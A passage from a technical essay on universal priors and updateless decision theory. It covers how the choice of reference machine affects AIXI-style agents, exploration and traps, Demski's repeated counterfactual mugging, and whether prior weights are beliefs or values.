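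Changing the prior used in the test, instead of the agent's prior, has the same effect. Suppose AIXI's first action under its own prior is a, and the test puts 0.999 of its weight on an environment that gives reward 0 forever after a and reward 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Only a policy that randomises its first action can score in between. Leike and Hutter also show that, for any computable policy, some universal mixture gives it almost the top score. One of their examples is the policy of doing nothing.

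Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the choice of universal machine, but every policy has it, even one that walks into a wall at every step. Suppose another policy does better than a policy π in some environment. The two must then take different actions after some history that both can reach. Leike and Hutter define an environment that replays this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. π does better in this environment, so the other policy doesn't Pareto dominate it. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program stores only one finite history and one action.

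### Whether the machines are contrived

Nobody would choose these machines without wanting a bad result. Leike and Hutter themselves say that the machines behind the dogmatic and indifference priors should count as unnatural, and they hope the examples will guide the search for natural ones. They and Leike also computed upper bounds on the compiler constants between each bad machine U′ and the ordinary machine U:

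| Prior | Extra bits to run U′ on U | Extra bits to run U on U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m), plus a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε), plus a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic), plus a constant | 0 |

The indifference machine is easy to exclude if the lifetime is long, since every program on it is longer than m bits. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. At ε = 0.01 it needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. (With the weight of ε/2 in the 2015 construction, the figure is 8.) A predictor that switched to this machine would make at most 7 or 8 more mistakes on a computable sequence, but an agent that switched might never try the better lever. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, the ordinary machine mainly needs a description of U and π, and a policy such as "always pull left" takes very few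 bits to describe. Requiring short compilers in both directions would therefore do little to exclude simple dogmas.

The objection still has some force, because the theorems prove that bad machines exist without showing that they are common, and a plain machine may well produce an agent that tries both levers. But Leike describes a result by Laurent Orseau that applies to every universal prior, natural or not. In Orseau's environment, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. The other sends the agent down a long corridor that gives no reward and leads back to the start. The corridor gets longer over time, so that if the agent enters at step t, at most 1/t of the value still ahead at that step is left when it returns.

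If AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often, its value at those times would shrink toward zero. Its own estimate of that value would also shrink toward zero, because AIXI learns to predict the results of its actions. But the environment is deterministic and AIXI's observations never contradict it, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. AIXI could always collect 1/2 there by staying put, so its estimate can't fall below w/2. AIXI must therefore stop entering the corridor at some step. Now consider another environment that matches this one until AIXI has stopped, after which the corridor leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI goes on collecting 1/2, so its value stays 1/2 short of the best possible.

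Orseau calls this the good-enough effect. The proof assumes only that the prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, so no choice of machine avoids the effect. The agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards, since its prior gave little weight to a change at that moment.

### What survives

AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value still converges to the true value under any universal prior, a result known as on-policy convergence. Even with a dogmatic prior, the agent on the slot machine learns that the left lever pays 0.2.

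Hutter proved a stronger result for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always return to any state and so can undo any mistake. In these processes, the value of a Bayes-optimal agent converges to the best possible if its effective horizon, the number of steps ahead that carry nearly all of its discounted value, grows without limit. Exploring an ergodic process to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible part of a growing horizon, so the agent could start exploring afresh at any time and lose almost no value. With a discount factor of 0.9, the effective horizon never grows, and a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent.

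The theorem also requires a prior that includes only ergodic processes. A universal prior includes environments with irreversible mistakes, and the perceived risk of making one can keep the agent from exploring even if its actual environment is ergodic.

In a related theorem, Hutter showed roughly that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if it is given a history generated by another policy that explores enough. This suggests adding exploration to the agent from outside.

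### Forcing the agent to explore

An asymptotically optimal agent's value approaches the best possible value over time in every environment in a class. Leike distinguishes several versions, which differ in which quantity must converge to zero. In the table, the shortfall is the best achievable value from the current history minus the agent's value.

| Version | What must shrink to zero | Results for computable environments |
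|---|---|---|
| Strong | The shortfall itself, with probability 1 | Impossible for any deterministic policy |
| In mean | The expected shortfall | Thompson sampling achieves it |
| Weak | The average shortfall over all steps so far, with probability 1 | BayesExp achieves it if the effective horizon grows slowly enough |

All three versions require the agent to keep exploring forever. A corridor that is closed today may be open tomorrow, so the agent must return infinitely often and walk its whole length each time. If the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, each walk takes up a fixed share of its life so far, and no deterministic policy can achieve even the weak version.

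BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, follows the most informative policy for a whole effective horizon when the most it could expect to learn about its environment exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold falls toward zero over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring.

Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the posterior, follows that environment's best policy for an effective horizon, and then draws again. A sampled environment that is too optimistic loses weight when the rewards are lower than it predicted, but following the policy of one that is too pessimistic may produce no evidence against it. The true environment always keeps some weight, however, and whenever the agent draws it or one like it, the rewards exceed what the pessimistic environments predicted.

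*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents a more recent universal agent, AIQI, as the first without a model of its environment. AIQI uses a universal mixture to predict the discounted reward that will follow each available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. With probability τ, it instead picks an action at random. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's shortfall eventually stays below any chosen tolerance with probability 1. A deterministic agent such as AIXI cannot do this for any tolerance below 1/4. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, Kim and Lee's sufficient condition for AIQI is a τ of at most 0.001.

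The proof depends on the random choices because they give every finite sequence of actions a positive probability, so the agent's predictions must eventually be accurate even for paths it rarely takes. This may take a very long time. With two actions and τ at 0.001, a particular five-step detour may have a probability of only about 3 × 10^−17 each time it becomes available. AIQI also needs a grain of truth, meaning that its class of predictors must contain the true distribution of its own future rewards. That distribution depends on the predictor itself, but reflective oracles can satisfy the condition. Kim and Lee add the same random choices to Self-AIXI, which lets them drop the strong assumptions that earlier convergence proofs for that agent required.

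Forced exploration leads agents into traps. Suppose that one of two actions ends all reward permanently. With τ at 0.001, AIQI takes that action at random at least once in 2,000 steps on average, and its chance of avoiding the action for 10,000 steps is below 1%. After that, AIQI satisfies the theorem, because every action is equally bad and therefore optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent has to enter every trap, since any of them might contain something valuable. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp takes exploratory actions even when it knows that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike proves that if the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes and the discounting is well behaved, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean also has an average reward loss per step that shrinks to zero.

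### The cost as judged from the prior

The exploring agents generally don't follow the policy with the highest prior value. An example of Leike's shows how much they can lose by this. A slot machine has 101 levers. One of them always pays 0.99. Exactly one of the other hundred pays 1, each with equal probability, and the remaining 99 pay nothing. The agent has 100 pulls. Always pulling the safe lever earns 99. Trying one unknown lever first, and going back to the safe one if it fails, earns

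0.01 · 100 + 0.99 · (99 · 0.99) ≈ 98.03

on average, so even one experiment costs about 0.97. Thompson sampling keeps trying unknown levers until it finds the one that pays 1, which takes about 50 pulls, and it earns only about 50. AIXI and an updateless agent with these weights would both choose the safe lever every time.

The benefits of exploration also come too late to add much discounted value. Leike observes that asymptotic optimality does not depend on any finite number of steps, while discounting gives the early steps the most weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent could act as badly as possible for its first 44 steps, lose more than 99% of the available value, and still be asymptotically optimal. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value comes within the tolerance of the best value under a universal mixture, but only after a long history, and their result gives no lower bound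 on AIQI's prior value.

The loss is even larger under the dogmatic prior. If the policy "always pull left" has value 0.2, an agent with ε = 0.01 expects pulling the right lever to reduce that value to less than 0.01, a loss of more than 95%. A designer who makes the agent pull the right lever anyway must have some other reason to think the experiment worthwhile, and the resulting policy has a far lower expected value under the agent's prior than the best policy.

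## What evidence can and cannot correct once the prior is fixed

Defenders of the universal prior often answer objections about the reference machine by arguing that, although two machines may start with very different weights, their predictions should converge as observations accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the convergence reply. It relies on a standard theorem about Bayesian learners. Suppose that every event with positive probability under one distribution over infinite sequences also has positive probability under a second. If a sequence is drawn from the first distribution and both are conditioned on longer and longer beginnings of it, then with probability 1 the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks toward zero. Hutter's *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* (2003) has a related result. If a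 computable distribution generates the sequence, a universal prior's predictions approach the true probabilities. The proof relies mainly on dominance.

Both theorems concern predictions that condition on the data. When an agent chooses a policy, whether evidence can make up for a bad prior depends on whether the agent is learning which world it is in, giving something up in one world to gain in another, or avoiding an experiment that would show its mistake.

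### Ordinary learning

Suppose the agent is in world A. The reference machine needs a 20-bit compiler to run A's program but not to run the program of a rival world B, and the two programs are otherwise equally long. The prior then gives B about a million times A's weight. The agent makes 100 observations, each twice as likely in A as in B. After this history h, its policy prescribes the act that scores best when each world is weighted by its prior times the probability of h in that world. The observations leave the prior ratio of A to B at 2^−20, but p(h | A) is 2^100 times p(h | B), so A counts 2^80, or about 10^24, times as much as B. The policy prescribes the act that is best in A unless another act would gain more than 10^24 times as much in B as it loses in A. Without the compiler bias, that threshold would be 2^100, or about 10^30.

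The bias causes losses early on. An agent that bets on A or B at even odds after every observation bets on the wrong world about 20 times before the evidence catches up. Real evidence is usually mixed, so the correction takes longer. Suppose a signal appears with probability 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B, and its absence is equally strong evidence for B. Then the average observation in A moves the odds by only a third of a bit, and the agent needs about 60 observations to overcome the 20-bit bias. After 100, a typical run favors A by about 16,000 to 1, but in roughly one run in ten the evidence has not yet overcome the bias.

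Evidence can change the relative weights of two worlds only if they predict different observations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* compares an endless string of zeros with one that switches to ones after the tenth zero. Both hypotheses predict the first ten zeros perfectly, so seeing them leaves their relative weights unchanged. The endless string has the shorter program on a natural machine, but the switching string has the shorter program on what the paper calls a "gruesome" one. However many zeros the agent has seen, some universal prior makes a one more likely next. The next bit will rule out one of these two hypotheses, but an agent that has to act before seeing it must rely on the prior, whether or not it updates.

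### Trade-offs between branches

In the counterfactual mugging with program-determined outcomes, Omega asks for $100 in world T, and in world R it gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid in T. Suppose the agent sees 100 signals in either world before Omega acts, and each signal is twice as likely in T as in R. The policy can make payment depend on the signals, so let x_h be 1 if it pays after signals h and 0 if it refuses.

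In T, the signals h appear with probability p(h | T), and paying then costs $100. In R, Omega has to predict what the agent would have done in T, so it must work out which signals T would have shown. It therefore considers h with probability p(h | T) too. The contribution of x_h to the prior value is

x_h · p(h | T) · (10,000 · w_R − 100 · w_T)

where w_R and w_T are the prior weights of the two worlds. In ordinary learning, data reduced B's influence through the factor p(h | B). Here the corresponding factor, p(h | R), doesn't appear. The factor p(h | T) multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so it can't affect which is larger. However many signals the agent sees, it pays if R's program is less than about 6.64 bits longer than T's, and otherwise refuses.

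An updating agent that hears Omega's request gives R a posterior weight of zero and refuses, whichever reference machine its prior uses. Posteriors from different machines therefore agree about R, as the convergence reply implies. But the updateless agent doesn't use R's posterior weight, so its policy can still depend on the machine.

### Demski's repeated mugging

Abram Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that this is a serious problem for updateless decision theory (UDT). In his main example, Omega tosses a fair coin once, and it lands on the side that requires the agent to pay. Omega then asks for $100 every week forever, always on the basis of that one toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted payment. Demski assumes that the agent values each dollar equally and discounts later weeks so that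 the totals stay finite.

Before discounting, every week's payment has an expected value of $4,950 under the prior, as in the single mugging. Each refusal lowers the total, so the updateless agent always pays. After ten years it has handed over about $52,000 for the sake of a world it has known since the first week is not its own. Demski suspects that many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week. For anyone who wouldn't, he replaces the coin with a digit of π, so that the world with the reward is mathematically impossible.

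One reader thought the example no different from a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and anyone who agrees to the first payment because of the prior has no arithmetical reason to stop. Demski later granted that the story mostly appeals to people who already share his intuition. The example still shows how losses from a mistake in the weights can accumulate. In ordinary learning, a 20-bit bias leads to a limited number of bad bets. If a machine's bias makes the agent pay in a repeated mugging, the agent pays again every week, and evidence that it is in the losing world never reduces the payments.

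#### Lizard World

The claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assumes that the agent's prior matches the problem as described. Demski's other example considers a more realistic agent, which has existed for a while, has learned about the world, and has good evidence that it now faces Omega. UDT then pays only if nothing else in its prior favours a different answer, which Demski thinks is unlikely for a broad prior such as Solomonoff's. He imagines a Lizard World, with a prior probability of one half, whose inhabitants richly reward any agent whose policy follows an updating decision theory. An updateless agent on Earth may refuse to pay Omega for the sake of the lizards' reward, even though it can see that there are no lizards. No-mega had the same effect on an agent that met Omega instead.

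If Earth and Lizard World have equal weight, the lizards need to offer more than $4,950 to change the agent's answer. If Lizard World's program is 20 bits longer, they need to offer more than about $5.2 billion. A simplicity prior therefore gives some protection, but a short program can specify an enormous reward, so the protection is reliable only if utility has an upper limit.

Critics of the example pointed out that updating agents have similar troubles. Such an agent might refuse apples all its life because its prior favours a god who rewards this after death. Demski replied that an updating agent can give such a god less weight when evidence counts against it, while the updateless agent keeps giving Lizard World its original weight. Another reader objected that some imaginary worlds reward a policy and others punish it, so their effects might cancel. Demski agreed that he had overstated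 how often such worlds would matter, but thought exact cancellation improbable.

#### What Demski concludes about learning

Demski concludes that UDT was invented to solve certain decision problems, but a realistic agent has to learn which problem it faces, and UDT does not reliably do so. He therefore calls the claim that UDT solves counterfactual mugging "somewhat imaginary". He describes a condition, Eventual Learning, that would remove the difficulty. At each time t, the agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time f(t), had it updated until then. The delay may be long, but f(t) must grow without limit, so the agent eventually takes account of every observation.

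Suppose the agent always uses beliefs that are ten weeks old. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, those beliefs never include the current toss, so the agent always pays and gains $4,950 a week on average. If Omega keeps returning to a single toss, the agent pays for ten weeks and then refuses. In the losing world, it loses $1,000, while an agent that never updates loses an unlimited amount.

This abandons the consistency that made updatelessness attractive. According to the original prior, the agent gives up $4,950 for every week after the tenth, so at the start it would pay to prevent itself from stopping. Demski doesn't claim that rational agents must satisfy Eventual Learning. The other way he sees to guarantee learning is to keep UDT and use a prior that limits how much one branch can depend on another. He considers the objection that UDT departs from the best play in its own branch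 only when it has a good reason, and that a prior with such limits is a delusion unless the limits hold in reality. He answers that reasons judged good by the prior are good only if the prior is good.

The critic also says that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself so that it doesn't. In 2024 Demski answered that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT "tiles", meaning that an agent using it would choose to keep using it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched basic tiling results for several versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust* (2025). Such results depend on their assumptions, and they don't show that the agent's prior is any good.

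#### When an updateless agent does learn

In a later post, *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski uses two examples to show what makes the difference. Designers are building a powerful machine and think people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows. The machine will find out which by observing people soon after it is switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The wrong choice is worth nothing. In the second example, people value their preferred thing as much in the other possible world as in their own.

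| Policy | Prior value if only one's own world counts | Prior value if both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, the updateless machine uses its observation and makes what people value, which is the best policy for any positive weights on the two hypotheses. In the second, the machine makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. If the puppy hypothesis has weight p, always making puppies is worth 180p, always making rainbows is worth 200(1 − p), and making what people value is worth the average of the two. So the machine ignores its observation for every value of p except 10/19, where all the policies tie. It always makes rainbows below that value and puppies above it. At 10/19 the two hypotheses' weights differ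 by only about 0.15 bits, and no compiler constant could guarantee the weights that precisely.

Demski says such preferences are hard to exclude because one world may contain a detailed simulation or mathematical description of another. The same dependence can arise if a predictor creates or destroys puppies in one world based on what the machine does in the other. A commenter thought that if people really care equally about both worlds, making rainbows is correct.

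### Traps

Updating doesn't help against a dogmatic prior. An agent that always pulls the left of two levers because it expects punishment for pulling the right one sees the same rewards whether or not the punishment is real. Leike and Hutter attribute this problem to discounting, which requires an agent to start earning reward before it has had time to explore.

In the mugging, the updateless agent already has conclusive evidence that it is in T, but it does not use that evidence to choose its policy. Exploring more might help an agent with a dogmatic prior, but it would not help the agent in the mugging.

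Demski notes in a footnote that a theorist who wants an agent to learn by exploring usually has to assume that the environment contains no irreversible traps. Similarly, a theorist who wants an updateless agent to learn may have to assume that no branch can depend on another forever. Demski doesn't think the real world is free of deadly traps, and he concedes that his repeated mugging is possible in reality. The two assumptions make learning possible to study, but a universal prior doesn't satisfy them, since it includes every computable world with a trap in it.

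### Choosing what to learn from

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, argues that an agent can't learn everything first and then decide which information should affect its acts. If the procedure for deciding depends on all the information, the agent has already let its acts depend on that information, and a predictor can take advantage of this. If the procedure doesn't depend on the information, the agent is simply being updateless. The agent must settle beforehand what its acts will depend on, using only its prior.

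Soto illustrates the problem with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who plans to watch the other and swerve if necessary will lose to anyone who foresees the plan. Suppose that losing is worth 0, making the other swerve is worth 1, and a crash is worth −10. If the driver's prior gives a probability q that the other will give way to a commitment to drive straight, the commitment is worth 11q − 10, which is positive when q exceeds 10/11. Two drivers who both put q at 0.95 each expect to gain 0.45, and they crash. Each could have avoided the crash by watching the other and swerving, but had committed, on the basis of the prior, to ignore what the other did.

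One reply to Soto was that an updateless agent can take in any information and respond as its earlier self would have wanted, so information never harms it. Soto agreed, and said that describing agents as afraid of information was a caricature. His point was that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs determines when its acts should depend on information. Agents with different priors will make different choices about this and may fail to coordinate.

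Another participant argued that an updateless agent should do at least as well as an updating one, because it can consider every updating policy and adopt one if it looks best. This is correct if policies are evaluated by the agent's prior. Soto answered that the world is so complex that any real agent's prior will leave out much that matters, and the agent must commit long before it has filled the gaps. A third reply noted that such a commitment helps only if others can predict the agent better than chance. This leaves some room to escape the problem, because an agent can make itself hard to predict by randomising or by using a procedure that takes a lot of computation to simulate.

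Demski hoped for a compromise in which the agent accepts Omega's repeated offer only a limited number of times. Soto replied that the prior would then decide some of the offers and the evidence would decide others, but the two would not jointly decide any single offer. Demski saw no conflict between the two views. Other proposals would revise the prior itself.

### How much of the convergence defence remains

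Here is what a biased reference machine can cost an agent in the examples above:

| | Updating agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, with 20 bits of bias and clear evidence | About 20 lost bets in total | The same |
| Mugging repeated on one toss | Nothing, because it refuses on every machine | $100 every week, if the bias makes it pay in T |
| Two levers that pay 0.2 and 0.9, with a dogmatic prior | 0.7 per pull on average, forever | The same |

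When the agent's actions affect neither the data it receives nor any other branch, the defence still holds, because the best updateless policy responds to each history as an updating agent would. When its actions do affect the data, both kinds of agent still learn to predict the results of what they do, but they may not learn what they would have gained by acting differently.

The defence fails for trade-offs between branches, and this failure affects only updateless agents. Under a universal prior, its seriousness depends on how much weight the prior gives to worlds that reward or punish the agent for its behaviour elsewhere, and on how nearly the incentives from those worlds cancel out. Program lengths determine both quantities before the agent has seen anything, and nobody has calculated either for any reference machine.

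## Are the weights beliefs, values, or open to revision?

If the choice of reference machine leads an updateless agent to pay Omega, no later evidence will stop it from paying. Whether this is a defect depends on what the weights are. If they are beliefs, some may be mistaken, and we would want a way to correct them, but if they express how much the agent cares about each world, there may be nothing to correct. Other responses let the agent revise its prior under limited conditions, or use several machines at once to avoid picking one.

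### Weights as degrees of concern

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai listed four things a weight on a possible world might mean and found a difficulty with each:

| Meaning of the weight | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| How likely this world is to be the only real one | Which world is real seems arbitrary, and we would be very lucky to be alive, since most possible worlds are lifeless |
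| How likely the agent is to be in this world, if all worlds are real | Before any observation there is no reason to favour one world, yet the weights can't all be equal |
| How real this world is, if some are more real than others | We know nothing about the process that makes some worlds more real |
| How much the agent cares about this world, if all worlds are real | The amounts seem arbitrary, though perhaps values are allowed to be |

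Dai's main complaint was that all four are arbitrary. A prior should represent total ignorance, but anyone who inspects a prior can extract information from it. For example, a universal prior reveals which universal machine its author used. Dai argued that we can trust a prior from our genes only if evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, and then the prior that evolution started from would have to represent total ignorance. He leaned toward the fourth meaning because arbitrariness is least of a problem there, but admitted that it may only add another hard problem to those already grouped under "values".

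Reading the weights as degrees of concern suits an agent that never updates. Once Omega has asked for the $100, the agent knows it is in world T, where it loses money, and not in world R, where Omega rewards payers. If R's weight is a belief about where the agent is, an agent that keeps that weight is acting on a belief it knows to be false. If the weight measures how much the agent cares about what happens in R, learning that it is in T gives the agent no reason to lower the weight, just as learning which city you live in gives you no reason to care less about people in other cities.

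We can't determine which reading is right from the formula for prior value, because each weight appears only multiplied by a utility. In the mugging example where program lengths set the weights, the agent using machine 1 gave T 16 times R's weight and paid, while the agent using machine 2 gave T 256 times R's weight and refused. An agent that weighted the two worlds equally but cared 16 times as much about a loss in T as a loss in R would rank every policy the same way as the machine 1 agent. On the concern reading, the machine 1 and machine 2 agents agree about every fact but disagree about how much T's losses matter. Whoever picks an agent's reference machine then also picks some of its values, even if they chose the machine because it was easy to program.

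#### Whether any prior is as good as another

A commenter under Dai's post objected that if the weights are values, the difference between a creationist and a rational atheist is a matter of taste, and we could care only about worlds where everything turns out as we wish. One reply was that we would have to choose the weights through moral philosophy, as we already choose the utility function. On this view, people care about other worlds too, so they don't adopt the wishful weights, just as they don't rewrite their utility functions to make every outcome infinitely good. The objector answered that there are infinitely many worlds where things go well by default, and saw no reason to worry about the simple ones.

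The reply to this was to ask whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real and that your decisions should depend on which ones you care about. If you would carry on much as before, you already care more about simple worlds. This test is a fair answer to the wishful thinker, but it is too coarse to select a reference machine, because someone who would carry on as before could agree with either machine 1 or machine 2 about Omega.

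David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, also doesn't want to treat a prior as a matter of taste. If a friend said there was a 50% chance that Bigfoot was standing in the next room, Matolcsi would want an argument against it. But some universal machine has that hypothesis built into its programming language, so a simplicity prior based on that machine can give it high probability. The reply that universal priors converge with enough evidence doesn't help someone deciding now whether to open the door.

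Matolcsi considers defining a probability by the odds at which a person would bet, and finds that the odds depend on values too. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. At each waking she chooses between two offers. One gives her a chocolate if the coin landed heads, and the other gives her a chocolate with probability p. If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, she is indifferent at p = 1/3. If they are worth no more than one, she cares only about getting at least one, and is indifferent when

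½ · p + ½ · (1 − (1 − p)²) = ½

which gives p ≈ 0.382. Her odds on heads depend on what she thinks of repeated experiences, so we can't recover her weights from her bets without knowing her values.

Matolcsi keeps probabilities for everyday questions such as rain. For more exotic ones, he asks only which action leads to a better world by his values. But carrying an umbrella helps him in the worlds where it rains and hinders him in the others, so he still needs to weigh worlds against each other, even if he doesn't call the weights probabilities. He leaves how to do this to later essays.

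The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Matolcsi cites as a sceptic about reducing probability to betting, finds it ethically dubious to treat the weights as degrees of concern when they come from program lengths. His example is a prior that also weights the people within a world by the length of the instructions needed to locate each one. If identical people sit in numbered rooms and the instructions give the room number in binary, room 1 takes one bit and room 10 takes four. When instructions of ℓ bits get a weight of 2^−ℓ, the agent cares eight times as much about the person in room 1 as about the person in room 10. Carlsmith compares this to caring more about people with blond hair. He grants that room numbers are a caricature, since nobody knows what the shortest instructions would be.

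A prior over whole worlds raises a similar worry. If the weights are beliefs, giving less weight to suffering in a complicated world is like spending less to prevent an unlikely accident. If they are degrees of concern, the agent accepts that the suffering is as real as any other but discounts it because the world is hard to describe on one particular machine.

### Revising the prior without updating on evidence

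We can also keep the weights as beliefs and let the agent change them for reasons other than ordinary evidence. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes this as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider agents that are unaware of some possibilities, as a player may not know a rule of a board game. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had at the start. It then follows the policy that is best under this prior among those consistent with its past actions.

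Their example is a game of chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor foresees Alice's policy and either swerves or dares, and Alice sees its move before making her own. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves when the predictor dares, and nothing if she dares when it swerves. An ordinary predictor swerves if it foresees that she will dare whatever it does, so Alice adopts the policy of always daring and expects to lose nothing. Then the predictor dares, and Alice thinks for the first time of the possibility that some predictors are crazy and always dare.

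Let c be the prior probability that Alice now thinks she should have assigned to the predictor being crazy. Under that prior, always daring has an expected value of −10c. Swerving whenever the predictor dares has a value of −1, because both kinds of predictor would dare against that policy. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if c is above 1/10.

Suppose c is 0.05. Alice can infer that this predictor is crazy, because an ordinary one would have swerved against her policy, but she still dares and crashes. If she updated on this evidence, she would swerve. The open-minded Alice has added a world to her prior and given it a weight, but she doesn't raise that weight when she sees evidence that she is in that world.

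If c is 0.2, she swerves, and an ordinary predictor can exploit this by daring, which makes her think of crazy predictors. She then loses 1 when she could have lost nothing. A closed-minded Alice, who ignores the new possibility, can't be exploited in this way, but she crashes into every crazy predictor. By the weights she would accept on reflection, she loses 2 on average with that policy, compared with 1 for swerving. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always be both unexploitable and optimal by its revised prior, and they prefer optimality.

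#### What revision can do about the machine

A universal prior already includes every computable world, so an ideal agent that uses one never becomes aware of a new computable world. A real agent does, but learning of one need not change the relative weights of the old ones. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities when a new possibility is added. Under this rule, machine 1's ratio of 16 to 1 between T and R would stay the same however many possibilities were added. Macé and colleagues note that philosophers have argued against reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, because a new possibility may itself be evidence about the old ones.

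They also want agents to be able to revisit a commitment after discovering better principles for setting priors. This could correct a bad choice of reference machine, but only if there are better principles to discover, which they say is unclear. Timing also matters, because an agent that starts to reflect after Omega has asked for money may build the request into its prior, as might a designer who chose the reference machine at that point.

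In his 2024 defence of open-minded updatelessness, Demski gives a reason to want revision anyway. Suppose designers want a machine to use their prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates, but can't tell which is theirs. The machine could find out by studying the designers. If it kept using an even mixture of the two, the results might be catastrophic by the designers' real prior, so they would want it to learn which candidate is correct. Demski thinks we are in a similar position with our own priors. His argument is convincing where there is something to learn, such as what the designers believe. It helps less if the candidates are the priors of two universal machines and nothing about the designers or the world favours either.

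Revision can also weaken the guarantees that make Bayesian learning attractive. Macé and colleagues took the term "open-minded" from a proposal by Wenmackers and Romeijn for Bayesians who add statistical hypotheses as they learn. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) show that learners who follow this proposal lose the standard guarantee that their predictions will merge with those of the true hypothesis, and they offer a forward-looking version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

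### Whether the agent would keep its own procedure

Before Alice thought of crazy predictors, she would have judged her later revision a mistake. Under her prior then, always daring was worth 0 and being open-minded could lose her 1, so she would have given up as much as 1 to prevent the change. But an agent needn't trust its present beliefs over its later ones. Demski points out that it can expect its later beliefs to be more accurate as long as it doesn't yet know in detail what they will be.

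Macé and colleagues think that an open-minded agent would want to close its mind only if staying open-minded took more computation, if it might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if others might respond differently to a closed-minded agent. The last condition applies to Alice, because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and may therefore be a more effective commitment.

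The tiling results of Demski and colleagues concern agents whose prior stays the same. Their simplest theorem covers UDT1.1, which chooses a whole mapping from observations to actions. It assumes that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without self-modifying. For example, a robot could pretend to resolder its circuits and then act as the new circuits would have made it act. The two policies have the same expected utility under the prior, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices in one calculation and never has to trust a later self.

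Dai's 2009 rule chooses one output at a time, so an agent using it must trust its other choices. One theorem assumes that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when judged separately. This excludes coordination failures like the one in the $10 and $20 game, but it comes close to assuming the trust that the theorem is meant to explain. Another theorem requires the agent to know that it will follow the rule, but not which actions the rule will select. It also assumes that each self-modification changes a single response and that the agent can estimate the value of its future choice as well as if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

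None of these theorems favours one reference machine over another. Under their assumptions, an agent using either machine's weights has no wish to change when it evaluates the change by those weights. The theorems also don't cover an open-minded agent, whose earlier and later choices maximise expected utility under different priors.

An agent can sometimes learn from evidence without revising its prior. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging in which the coin's bias is unknown, every bias is equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses. Omega asks for $10 after heads and pays $100 after tails to an agent that would have paid. If Omega considers only what the agent would have done after those same practice tosses, the best policy uses them to estimate the chance of heads and pays when it is below 10/11. If the reward instead depends on the total probability of paying over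 all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy always pays. In the first case the agent learns about the coin's bias with its prior fixed, but it could not learn from practice tosses which universal machine to use.

### Averaging over machines

Suppose that the agent gives machine j a weight v_j and ranks policies by their average prior value. If w_j(P) is the weight that machine j gives to world P, then

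Σ_j v_j · V_j(π) = Σ_P [ Σ_j v_j · w_j(P) ] · U(P, π)

The expression in square brackets is a single weight for world P, so the agent is using another universal prior. This prior depends on the weights v_j just as the earlier priors depended on the machine.

In the mugging, let R's weight on machine 1 be 1. Paying beats refusing by 8,400 on machine 1 and loses by about 0.95 on machine 2, where both worlds have much longer programs. The averaging agent pays unless it gives machine 2 more than about 8,800 times machine 1's weight. We could instead rescale each machine's weights so that R weighs 1 on both, which doesn't change the policy either machine favours on its own. Paying then wins by 8,400 on machine 1 and loses by 15,600 on machine 2, so an agent that weights the machines equally refuses. The 10 extra bits that machine 2 needed for both worlds made no difference when we used one machine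 at a time, but they decide the result when we average.

There are infinitely many universal machines, so their weights can't all be equal. Weighting each machine by the length of its description requires choosing a machine on which to measure that length. Müller's random walk would avoid this choice, but it gives no weights for the set of all universal machines.

### Guarding against the worst machine

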